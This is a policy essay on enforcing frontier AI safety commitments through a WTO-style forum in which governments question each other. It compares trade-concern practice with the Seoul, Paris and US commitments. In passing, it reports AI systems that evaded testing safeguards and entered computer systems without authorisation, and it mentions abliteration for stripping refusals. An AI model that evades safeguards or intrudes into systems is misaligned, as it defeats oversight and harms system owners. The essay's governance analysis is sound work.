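# Peer-raised concerns as a way to enforce international frontier AI commitments

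## How states question each other at the WTO, and the idea of doing so for AI

A specific trade concern (STC) is a question or complaint that one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) raises with another, in committee, about a particular rule or practice. Members have raised well over a thousand STCs since 1995, on matters such as tyre certificates and pesticide residues, and most never become legal disputes. No judge hears these concerns, and members don't vote on them. Governments and companies have made public promises about the safety of the most capable AI models, and a similar committee is one conceivable way to expose broken promises and press for a remedy.

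Between 2013 and 2016, for example, twelve members questioned Chile at eleven consecutive meetings about a draft regulation on food labels. To reduce obesity, Chile wanted packages to carry warnings about high levels of sugar, sodium, saturated fat and calories. The other governments objected that the labels would restrict trade and depart from international standards, and that the thresholds had no scientific basis. Large food producers used the discussions to pressure the Chilean regulators and threatened legal action. Chile kept its warning label but altered the design and allowed several years for the change, and no government brought a WTO case. Holzer (2018), in *Addressing Tensions and Avoiding Disputes*, credits the committee's discussions with influencing the design and helping to win the delay. She draws on the committee's records, interviews with trade delegates, and her own observations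 of the committee as a visiting scholar at the WTO. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this Chile would have conceded anyway, to the companies or to its own voters.

Many concerns are about smaller matters. Of the plant-health concerns discussed in 2016, the WTO (2017) listed only one as resolved, and it was about the high cost of certifying mangoes for export to the United States.

### The committees and their business

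Governments use the WTO to negotiate common trade rules, monitor how members apply them, and settle disputes about them. It had 164 members in 2019. Two of its agreements reach unusually far into domestic lawmaking. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers product rules, standards and testing requirements, and the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers food safety and animal and plant health. Both let each government decide how much protection its people should have, but forbid discrimination between trading partners and rules that restrict trade more than their purpose requires. A government planning a rule that would significantly affect trade and is not based on an international standard must normally notify the other members in advance and give them time to comment. Members sent 3,065 TBT notifications in 2018, according to *Facilitating trade through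 regulatory cooperation*, a joint study by the WTO's staff and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

Each agreement has a committee in Geneva, open to all members. Trade diplomats and standards officials attend, sometimes with the regulators who wrote the rule being discussed, and many of the same people regularly return to the TBT Committee. They exchange information about regulation that is still taking shape and agree on guidance, such as the recommendation that governments allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft. Trade concerns take up a large part of the agenda. The TBT Committee discussed 79 of them at its hundredth meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). The SPS Committee had heard 78 the week before, only five of them new. The new ones included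 concerns about Japan's delays in approving beef from Paraguay and Colombia's refusal to recognise Chile as free from avian influenza (WTO, 2026). The Council for Trade in Goods (the Goods Council), which oversees the goods committees, heard 38 concerns that same month, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

*The role of WTO Committees through the lens of Specific Trade Concerns* (Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini, 2020) defines specific trade concerns as formal queries to a member about its "action or inaction", which sometimes also aim to change its behaviour. In the meeting, a delegate reads a prepared statement, the other side reads a prepared reply, and other members may add their support. The chair then moves on to the next item. The committee does not decide who was right and cannot impose a penalty.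 A member that dislikes the reply can raise the concern again at the next meeting or start a formal dispute, a separate procedure with a panel of adjudicators.

Each government decides for itself whether another has kept to the rules and what to do about it, though the minutes can look like a record of litigation. As Holzer points out, governments phrase their concerns much as they would a legal complaint, often alleging that a rule breaks a particular provision, and the secretariat files each concern rather like a case.

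### From a consultation clause to a procedure

Nobody designed the practice as a means of enforcement. It began under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty system that preceded the WTO. In 1979 some GATT members concluded an agreement on product rules, known as the Standards Code, with its own committee. On 19 June 1980 the United States complained there about new British health and veterinary requirements for poultry. British plants had two years to adapt but American plants did not, which the United States considered discriminatory. It asked the committee to investigate and to get Britain to agree to treat both alike, and it called on the other parties to take a position. In seeking an investigation and something close to a collective verdict, the United States asked rather more of the committee than governments do today.

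When the WTO began work in 1995, its members continued the practice. Its legal basis is limited. Article 13.1 of the TBT Agreement provides for a committee that gives members "the opportunity of consulting on any matters" about the agreement's operation, and the SPS Agreement provides for a regular forum for consultations. Neither agreement sets out a procedure for complaints or requires anyone to reply to one. The WTO and OECD report that delegates at the early meetings took the floor to describe the problems their industries were having abroad, and that the government concerned only sometimes answered.

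The name "Specific Trade Concerns" dates from 2004, when it first appeared as a heading in the TBT Committee's minutes. In November 2009 the committee adopted a written procedure, which set notice periods so that governments could prepare answers and included provisions to improve follow-up and reduce repetition. The committee revised the procedure in 2018. Members raised 12 new concerns in 2005 and 46 in 2009, so most of the growth in new concerns came before the procedure and was probably a reason for it. Old concerns also stayed on the agenda, and the number of concerns at a typical meeting rose from between 10 and 15 in the first decade to between 50 and 60 from 2011.

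This history is partly encouraging for anyone designing a similar forum. Governments began questioning each other under a general right to consult, without a treaty article on peer questioning, and the details followed almost thirty years later. But that right was part of an agreement full of binding obligations, backed after 1995 by a working court. When the United States or Chile's critics asked a question, they could point to a duty that the other side had already accepted.

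### How a question can change conduct

Soft enforcement means trying to make a government keep a rule through questions, publicity and repetition, without a ruling or penalty. A trade concern binds no one, so any effect it has must come by other means. The trade literature describes four: clarification, the correction of an oversight, peer pressure, and the warning that a dispute may follow.

Some concerns seek only clarification. An exporter may be unable to find out whether a new rule covers its product or when the rule takes effect. Its government asks in Geneva, and a clear answer settles the matter. Requests for further information were the most common element of TBT concerns between 1995 and 2017. Members made them 371 times, compared with 333 complaints about unnecessary barriers to trade and 170 about discrimination. WTO and OECD cite research by Cho, Radecki and Suh suggesting that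 concerns of this kind are also the most likely to reach some form of resolution. This is unsurprising, since giving information is much easier for a government than rewriting a law.

A question can also alert a government to a mistake. Officials who draft a rule for domestic reasons may not notice how it affects producers elsewhere, or may forget to notify it. In the TBT Committee, 56% of the concerns first raised in 2017 were about measures that the regulating government had not notified, although some of those measures followed international standards and did not require notification. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues found that 46% of TBT concerns between 1995 and 2017 related to notified drafts, which a ministry can still amend without admitting that it passed a bad law. In 2003, other members first complained that the European Union had not notified its chemicals regulation, known as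 REACH. The EU then notified it, and members went on to raise concerns about its substance on and off for 14 years.

Peer pressure works on governments that act deliberately. Every WTO member can listen to the exchange, and the minutes are public. If a government replies evasively, the concern may return to the agenda a few months later with more governments behind it. Four members first raised concerns in the SPS Committee about an EU proposal on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, and another forty came to support them over time. Holzer thinks such joint complaints are more likely to succeed. A government can ignore one exporter more easily than a quarter of the membership. Much of the evidence for this channel comes from people close to the WTO. Its own staff or visiting scholars wrote the main studies, which rely a good deal on what delegates say about their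 own work.

Finally, a member can use a concern to warn another government that it has read the rule closely and found what may be a breach. A statement in committee is cheap compared with a WTO dispute. Holzer cites an estimate that initiating a dispute costs $500,000 on average and that legal fees can reach $10 million. By March 2019 members had discussed more than 1,000 concerns in the TBT and SPS Committees but had brought only around 100 disputes under the two agreements, of which about 20 led to a published ruling.

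Those figures do not show that 900 disputes were avoided. Many concerns were never worth a formal dispute, and a concern can drop off the agenda because the member that raised it gave up. Governments also bring disputes without first raising the issue in the committee. Holzer counted 35 such disputes with a TBT element up to the end of 2017, compared with 15 TBT concerns that became formal disputes. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, finding that concerns about drafts were less likely to escalate than concerns about measures already adopted. This would fit the idea that early questions prevent later disputes, but it would also fit the possibility that the disagreements that last until a rule is in force are the most serious ones.

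### The same device for AI

Suppose that governments met two or three times a year to question each other about frontier AI commitments, meaning public undertakings by states or companies on the safety of the most capable models. One government, the raising state, would put a safety concern, which is a question about how another, the answering state, was handling such a commitment. The concern might be about a lapse, meaning a failure to keep the commitment or to make a company under one's jurisdiction keep it. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly this forum, so any judgment about whether it would reveal lapses and get them corrected has to draw on experience from trade and other fields. The main difference is that in trade, states usually object that a rule is too strict, whereas safety concerns would usually be about a government or a company doing too little. Chile's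 critics wanted a health regulator to require less, and later. A raising state in an AI forum would more often want a regulator to require more, perhaps of a company that the answering state regards as a national asset. Trade complaints also usually start with an exporter who notices at once that a foreign rule is reducing sales and calls the ministry, but nobody loses a sale when a developer quietly skips a safety test.

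WTO members can complain about inaction. Paraguay's complaint against Japan was about an approval that had not come, and many TBT concerns are about notifications that a government never sent. In those cases, however, someone with a commercial reason to complain could see that the government had not acted. Copying the WTO's practice too closely is also risky, because a committee that let members question any AI rule they disliked could hear mostly from governments whose companies found another country's safety requirements a nuisance, and it would then press for weaker rules.

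## Which frontier AI commitments a state could be questioned about

Frontier AI commitments are seldom as easy to check as the duty under trade rules to notify other governments of a new regulation. That duty falls on the government introducing the regulation, anyone can check whether a notification arrived, and it is due before the regulation is final. To show that another state has fallen short of a frontier AI commitment, a state also has to know who was supposed to act, what outsiders would have seen if they had, and by when.

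Under this test, a clause needs a clear actor, an act that outsiders can observe, and a time. If the actor is unclear, the answering state can reply that someone else was responsible. If outsiders can't observe the act, the state can say it has complied and nobody can contradict it. If there is no time, it can keep replying that work is under way without ever missing a deadline. The time can be a calendar date, a stage such as "before release", or an interval such as "every year".

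A government could ask another what it has done about almost any promise, and the question can be useful even if the clause fails the test. The test is for establishing that a government has not kept its promise, which is harder.

A state can be questioned about a commitment even if it is not legally binding. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers committed to "explore" cooperation on AI in six areas, including the sharing of testing practices between their AI institutes. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Norway therefore could not sue Britain over it, but could still ask in a meeting what progress Britain had made. However, a commitment to "explore" requires very little, since a single phone call between two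 officials would satisfy it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of existing and proposed arrangements, found that many initiatives similarly rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

### Promises made before 2026

The best-known company promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments negotiated together. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies said that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. It is clear who would act and roughly when, but the act is a decision to hold back, which each company bases on its own assessment of the risk. Outsiders can see which models a company releases, but they have no way of knowing whether it should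 have withheld one.

Another Seoul promise passes all three parts. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would measure and handle severe risks, before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Anyone could check that day which companies had published. Now that the deadline has passed, the clause is useful mainly against a company that never published a framework. The frameworks may contain more precise promises than the Seoul text, although a company can rewrite its own framework.

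The Seoul commitments still have some standing, because governments and companies meeting in Paris in November 2026 listed them among the work they were building on. However, they did not repeat the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the Paris signatories had not agreed on any shared risk limits.

Ministers at the Seoul summit also signed their own statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories as the European Union and 27 countries, including the United States but not China. They agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, but a government can hold that view without acting on it.

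The G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, began its Hiroshima process in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. These reports are useful to a committee because they are public and fairly detailed. A delegate could ask a government whether it had checked a report from a company in its territory. But reporting is voluntary, so a company that doesn't submit a report hasn't broken a commitment.

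One treaty has a reporting duty of the right form, because it specifies an actor, an act and a time. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Each party must report to the others within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to carry out the treaty. The parties' conference may also discuss how states apply the convention, which makes it quite similar to a trade committee. However, the treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves out national security, and gives states a good deal of choice about how they deal with private companies. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The duty to report binds only states that have ratified, so a designer has to check the list of ratifications rather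 than signatures. The governments and companies that met in Paris did not mention the convention when they listed earlier work.

### What leaders asked for in September 2026

In September 2026 a group of leaders published a short statement on frontier models in response to AI systems that had got round testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without authorisation. The Finnish president's office posted the statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

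The leaders made three requests in the statement. They called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also called on members of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

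The clause on testing before deployment specifies a fairly concrete act and when it should happen. But the leaders were asking companies to do it, and the companies did not sign. Only a legislature can make testing mandatory in any useful sense, so a fair question to Germany or Australia would be whether it was preparing such a law. Either could truthfully reply that it had called for testing but never promised to legislate, though that reply would embarrass a government that was resisting such a law at home.

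The request about incidents is a better starting point because the governments addressed it partly to themselves. If a signatory hid a serious incident from the others, they could expect an explanation. But the leaders did not define a serious incident or say how soon a government should report one. Until someone does, a delegate can establish only that a government has shared nothing so far.

### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

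On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed a longer text, known as both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration. Accounts of who signed it differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc counted six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better guide for now because a signatory government published it, but a forum based on the declaration would need an official list before its first meeting. Otherwise, a state such as the United Kingdom might respond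 to a question by denying that it had signed.

The declaration contains only one firm promise made by governments alone. They committed to offer secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is probably the best clause in the declaration for a committee to question a state about. Each signatory government is responsible for keeping the promise, and anyone can find out whether a channel exists, who runs it, and whether the law protects people who use it. The clause lacks only a date. Governments also recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but they did not promise to pass any.

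The companies made more promises, and more specific ones. They committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but did not specify to whom. A public disclosure is easy to check, but a company could perhaps satisfy the clause with a confidential briefing to one ministry. They also agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. With these conditions, a company that turned an evaluator away could nearly always defend itself.

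Developers made a firmer commitment on shutdown, promising to implement mechanisms that can halt models within their control, even during training and internal use. Whether such a mechanism exists is a factual question, but the evidence is inside the company. A government could ask whether anyone independent had watched a shutdown test, but it would have to take the answer largely on trust.

The companies only acknowledged the risk that safeguards could be removed, including by abliteration (editing a model's internals so that it no longer refuses harmful requests). They recognised that their internal governance must include continuous risk management, monitoring, adversarial testing and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They also made an open-ended commitment to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

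Some commitments are shared by all signatories. Governments, researchers and developers agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive findings of "our evaluations" in a standard format, and to create a public repository. Publication is easy to observe, but "our" might refer to a government's AI institute, a company, or both. France could fairly ask Britain whether the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, would publish in the agreed format, and Britain could fairly ask in return when the signatories would agree on one.

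Another joint clause reaches furthest into company conduct. The signatories committed "to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. Companies must therefore obey the standards, and the natural reading is that governments must make them do so. A committee could then respond to a company's failure by questioning the government's supervision. But the duty depends on national standards, and a government that has recognised none has nothing to enforce. The clause may therefore demand the most of governments that have already done the most. A committee could sensibly start by asking which standards each signatory has recognised and which authority oversees them.

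The signatories also committed to sharing information and giving early warning, and recognised the value of timely reports about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI systems. They agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", though nothing in the text has a deadline. A questioning forum could be one such mechanism.

### The American commitment

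The United States did not sign the Paris text, but on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes four points centred on internal controls and independent audits. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend), and to give the staff who oversee this enough power to prevent models from hacking into other systems. An independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on these controls.

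President Donald Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objected that the agreement leaves audits to the companies' own boards and assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Görgen also pointed out that Trump signed the document, which makes it somewhat more than a private pledge. No other state is a party, though, so if France asked about the agreement, the United States could reply that it had promised France nothing. It is also hard for another state to observe a board committee that reports inside the company.

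The table applies the test to the main clauses.

| Clause | Actor | What outsiders can observe | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Each company | The published framework | By February 2025 | Passes, but the date has gone |
| Seoul: hold back a model if its risks cannot be mitigated | Each company | Very little | Before development or deployment | Fails on the act |
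| Hiroshima: report on the code of conduct | Companies that volunteer | The published report | No duty to report | Useful for questions, not for showing a lapse |
| Council of Europe: report on carrying out the treaty | Each state that has ratified | A report to the other parties | Within two years, then periodically | Passes, but covers little of frontier safety |
| Call for Control: mandatory testing | Companies, though only states can make it mandatory | A testing law | Before deployment | A request, not a promise |
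| Call for Control: explore a new institution | All UN members | Talks, perhaps | None | Fails |
| Paris: whistleblower channels | Each signatory government | The channel and its legal protections | None | Lacks only a time |
| Paris: ensure compliance with safety standards | All signatories | Recognised standards, some supervision | None | Usable where a national standard exists |
| Paris: publish evaluation findings | All signatories | The published findings | None | Lacks a clear actor and a time |
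| Paris: disclose capabilities and risks | Each developer | The disclosure, if public | None | Close, but aimed at companies |
| Paris: shutdown mechanisms | Each developer | Little without inspection | None | Fails on act and time |
| US Joint Commitment: board review of controls | Six companies | Little, as reports go to the board | None reported | Fails on act and time |

No frontier safety clause that a state could be questioned about has a deadline still ahead. This would be fairly easy to fix. The TBT Committee agreed on a recommended comment period without renegotiating its treaty, and an AI committee could start the same way, by agreeing on a date by which each government should have its whistleblower channel open.

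### When a company makes the promise and a state must answer

Companies have made most of the precise promises, but only states would sit on the committee. This is harder to fix than missing dates, which are a drafting problem. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct does not normally count as the conduct of its home state. If Mistral AI failed to disclose a known risk, France would be at fault only if it had breached a duty of its own, such as a duty to supervise the company.

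Trade officials have already argued over whether governments must answer for private standards. In 2005 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines complained in the SPS Committee about EurepGAP, a private scheme through which European supermarkets demanded more of the country's banana growers than EU law did. The EU replied, in effect, that the scheme was not its own. The SPS Agreement requires members to take "such reasonable measures as may be available to them" so that non-governmental bodies in their territory comply, but governments argued for years about whether this covered supermarkets. An AI forum that didn't settle whether states must answer for private companies could expect the same argument, probably early on.

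The simplest solution is to question the state's supervision. The raising state would ask what the answering state had done to find out whether a company tests its models, and what it did once it knew, rather than why the company had failed to test a model. This fits a committee of governments, since each answers for its own officials, and the Paris clause on ensuring compliance gives it some textual support. The weakness is that a government with no law on the subject can give a true but unhelpful answer, that the promise was voluntary and the ministry has no power to demand documents.

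States could also adopt the companies' promises as their own. Similarly, each WTO member lists its tariffs in a schedule that the others can hold it to. A government might list the pledges that developers in its territory have made, add a date to each, and commit to making sure they are kept. The committee would then have clear promises by states to question them about. But governments would be taking on a risk that they only partly control, and would have good reason to list only the easiest pledges. Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment is perhaps the closest a state has come to adoption so far, and it created no duty towards any other government.

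Alternatively, the forum could let companies answer for themselves. The case for this is stronger after Paris, because the companies' chief executives signed the same document as the heads of government and arguably made them a promise. Company staff also know the facts, whereas a diplomat reading out a prepared reply about a shutdown mechanism may not understand it or be able to answer a follow-up question. But a company could decline to attend, or use the time for public relations. Its presence might also let the government avoid accountability, since a minister could refer every awkward question to the company.

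These options can be combined. Governments already bring regulators to the TBT Committee to explain their rules, and a government could likewise bring a company's safety staff to supply the facts while remaining responsible for the answer. This works only for companies whose governments belong to the forum, and at present few of the important companies meet that condition. Of the nine companies on the Dutch list, three have their headquarters in a signatory state: Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France and Synthesia in the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian. These six, which include the two companies that make the most capable models on the list, would have no home government in the forum to answer questions about them.

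### The AI powers outside

The United States signed the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024 but neither of the two international texts of autumn 2026, the Call for Control and the Paris text, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. China signed none of the three, although a Chinese company had joined the Seoul commitments. India signed in Seoul but is on neither of the later lists. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed the Call for Control by 22 September but are on the Dutch list for Paris. Germany signed the Call for Control but is not on the Dutch list. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists. Google and Meta signed the American commitment but did not join the Paris one.

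If a forum admitted only the states that signed in Paris, they could question each other about whistleblower channels, national standards and the publication of test results, which might be worthwhile in itself. Some could also answer for part of what American companies do, because those companies have offices and customers in their territory. But no member could explain how the US government supervises OpenAI or how the Chinese government supervises its developers. Members might also hesitate to press each other. A French minister, for example, will not want to explain Mistral AI's shortcomings in public while Google's go unmentioned. Trade committees have less of this difficulty because the United States and China are both members and have to answer questions too.

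Companies could partly fill the gap. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in their own names, and a forum could invite them without asking the US government to join. They would then be answering foreign governments' questions on a subject where their own government has accepted no duty. It is unclear whether they would attend if they expected hostile questions rather than friendly ones.

The other option is a larger forum. Shortly before the Call for Control appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies, as Stanciuc reported in September. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that the British government intended to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20's membership would be close to ideal, since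 it includes the United States, China and India. But the G20 works by consensus, so any one of the three could block a clause on mutual questioning, or agree to it only after removing everything that could embarrass a government.

The UN has an even wider membership. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments use it to exchange views and experience, but it does not oblige any of them to answer for particular conduct. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN framework, while the United States sees no need for global controls. Some weeks earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) had described the two countries as moving apart.

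China's position leaves room for a UN forum but does not commit China to answering questions about a Chinese developer. The American objection to global controls need not extend to a committee that only asks questions, though the United States might well see such a committee as a step towards controls. Britain might have the best chance with a modest request that each G20 member publish, by a fixed date, which authority supervises its frontier developers and what that authority may demand of them. A government could comply without passing a new law, and other governments would then know which authority to ask about.

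## How a lapse would come to light and who would raise it

A government can't question another about a broken promise until it learns of the lapse and decides it is worth raising. In trade, exporters who are losing money usually tell their government about the lapse and press it to respond, but frontier AI has no obvious equivalent to these exporters.

### How trade officials find out

A ministry planning a product rule gives notice of it through ePing, an online service that the WTO launched in 2016 with the United Nations and the International Trade Centre. Companies and officials can register an interest in a product and market, such as cosmetics sold in Kenya, and receive daily or weekly alerts. They can also look up whom to contact and request an unofficial translation of the draft, according to the WTO's technical assistance report for 2025.

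An exporter that sees a problem tells its own government, which can write to the other country's enquiry point. Each WTO member must keep such an office to answer questions about its product rules. Holzer found that delegates often base their concerns on what domestic producers tell them. Most of this correspondence never reaches the committee. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues cite research by Karttunen showing that the EU raised only about 20% of the comments it sent to foreign enquiry points as trade concerns. An AI forum could easily copy the enquiry points. Each government would name an official whom the others could ask, for instance, whether a developer had reported an incident, and the committee could concentrate on the questions left unanswered.

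Governments often fail to notify measures. Between 1995 and 2017, 32% of new TBT concerns were about unnotified measures, and a further 22% were about measures that governments notified only after adopting them. The unnotified share was unusually high in 2017, at 56%, but it was already rising before then. The WTO's *Twenty-First Annual Review of the Implementation and Operation of the TBT Agreement* (2016) put it at 51% of all concerns discussed in 2015. The WTO's overview of the year to September 2025 counts 39 new concerns without giving the share, so it is unclear whether governments have improved. They do notify more measures, with a record 5,206 TBT notifications of new or changed measures in 2025, according to Business and Maritime West Africa's *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns* (2026), but that count excludes the measures they did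 not notify.

Other governments learn of unnotified rules because somebody has to obey them. In July 2011 South Korea's tax service published a notice requiring whisky bottles to carry radio-frequency tags. The United States raised it in committee and invited Korea to notify the measure and allow time for comment. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues call such a concern a sort of "reverse notification", because the complaining government tells the other members what the regulating government should have told them. Late notifications come to light in the same way. In 2006 the EU complained that China's notifications of new rules on wireless network products were dated 31 January, the day before the rules took effect.

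Self-reporting works even less well where a report could be used as evidence against the government that files it. WTO members must report their subsidies, which other members may then challenge. By the end of April 2026, 100 members had not submitted their 2025 reports and 80 still owed reports for 2021, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). Some of these governments probably lack the staff to report and aren't hiding anything. Still, a report that a national AI company skipped a safety test would be more like a subsidy report than a notice about cosmetics, because it could also be used against the government that filed it. A forum that relied on governments to report such lapses would probably hear of very few.

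### What a foreign government can learn about an AI developer

WTO notifications contain almost nothing about frontier AI. Members sent only five AI-specific TBT notifications between 2021 and September 2025, and notifications describe governments' rules, not companies' conduct. A government that wants to know whether a foreign developer has kept its promises needs other sources, and most of those available provide more information to the developer's home government than to anyone else.

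Company safety reports are the easiest to use, since anyone can read them and notice when one is missing. But the company decides what goes in. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should then share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". If OpenAI left out a worrying test result on these grounds, US officials might receive it without French officials knowing it existed.

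Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests a way to make these reports easier to check. Before training a model, a company could state its expected finish date, the computing power it would use, the capabilities it expected, and which outside bodies would test the model and for how long. After release, others could compare the plan with what happened. If a company had announced eight weeks of outside testing but released the model after three, a delegate could ask why testing was five weeks shorter than planned. Belfield accepts that companies may regard some of this information as commercially sensitive, in which case it too would go only to governments they trust.

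Government evaluation institutes can find things that a company left out of its report, because they test the model themselves. Other governments learn only what the institute publishes or passes on. An institute that tests by agreement with the developer also has a reason to be discreet, since the developer could respond to a public accusation by denying it access to the next model. American testing is particularly hard to follow from abroad. In *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, describes a voluntary White House process for evaluating advanced models for cyber risks. The White House has disclosed so little about it that US allies, Congress and the developers all struggle to judge how rigorous it is. An ally could reasonably ask in committee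 what the process involves, and Washington could answer without revealing any company's secrets.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company may see more than any institute, including unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving such evaluators employee-level access and letting them publish their findings with only limited redactions. The following month, Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Foreign governments will be able to read what these evaluators publish, but the arrangement covers only developers that volunteer for it. Nguyen also points out that in many cases AI companies have paid the same evaluators for testing services and hired away their staff. Nguyen warns that US allies will not regard the system as independent unless the evaluators have separate funding and guaranteed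 access. Allies might therefore discount a favourable report, but the company's home government would find an unfavourable one much harder to dismiss.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The public has no right to see those incident reports, but the office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Foreign governments can therefore read the frameworks but will learn about incidents late and without names. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. It argues that California still has work to do to ensure the government receives enough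 information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

California would not have a seat on a committee of national governments. If Japan asked about an incident at a Californian company, the US delegate could reply that the report had gone to state officials and that federal officials had not seen it. Trade law addresses a similar problem by requiring national governments to disclose certain local government rules, and an AI forum could ask each member to collect relevant information from its states or provinces.

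The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, in this case to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand technical documentation as well. These duties apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it is based, so European officials may know more about an American or Chinese developer than any other foreign government does. But they must keep much of this information confidential, so a Commission official might know that a company had concealed an incident and be unable to mention it in Geneva. The EU could still ask an open question to which it already knew the answer. That might be quite effective, but governments outside the EU would not have this advantage.

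Whistleblowers can reveal undocumented facts, such as a manager's decision to drop a test. If governments open the channels they promised in Paris, France could hear from staff at Mistral AI, and Britain perhaps from staff in the London offices of American companies. The declaration doesn't require governments to tell each other what they hear, and a government may have to keep quiet to protect the whistleblower, so the others are more likely to find out from a newspaper.

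### Breaches, rewritten promises and incidents

The lapses that matter to a committee are breaches, in which a company fails to do what its promise currently requires. Not all publicised failures in AI safety are breaches. A company that rewrites its promise before the promised act is due may have behaved badly, but it has not broken the new text. An incident, in which something goes wrong with a model, can happen to a company that has kept every promise it made.

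Google came close to a breach in 2025. On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report, and it published a short one about three weeks later. Journalists and researchers noticed the gap without inside information, because such reports had become usual for major releases. In August TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it had honoured them. The companies that signed the commitments promised "public transparency" about how they carry them out, but the text sets no deadline for a report on each model, so neither side could prove the other wrong. A committee that met three times a year could have raised the matter before the parliamentarians did, and could at least have asked Britain or the United States how long after a release a report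 should appear.

Researchers can also look for breaches systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined promises that 16 companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Companies averaged 17% on this, and eleven of them scored zero.

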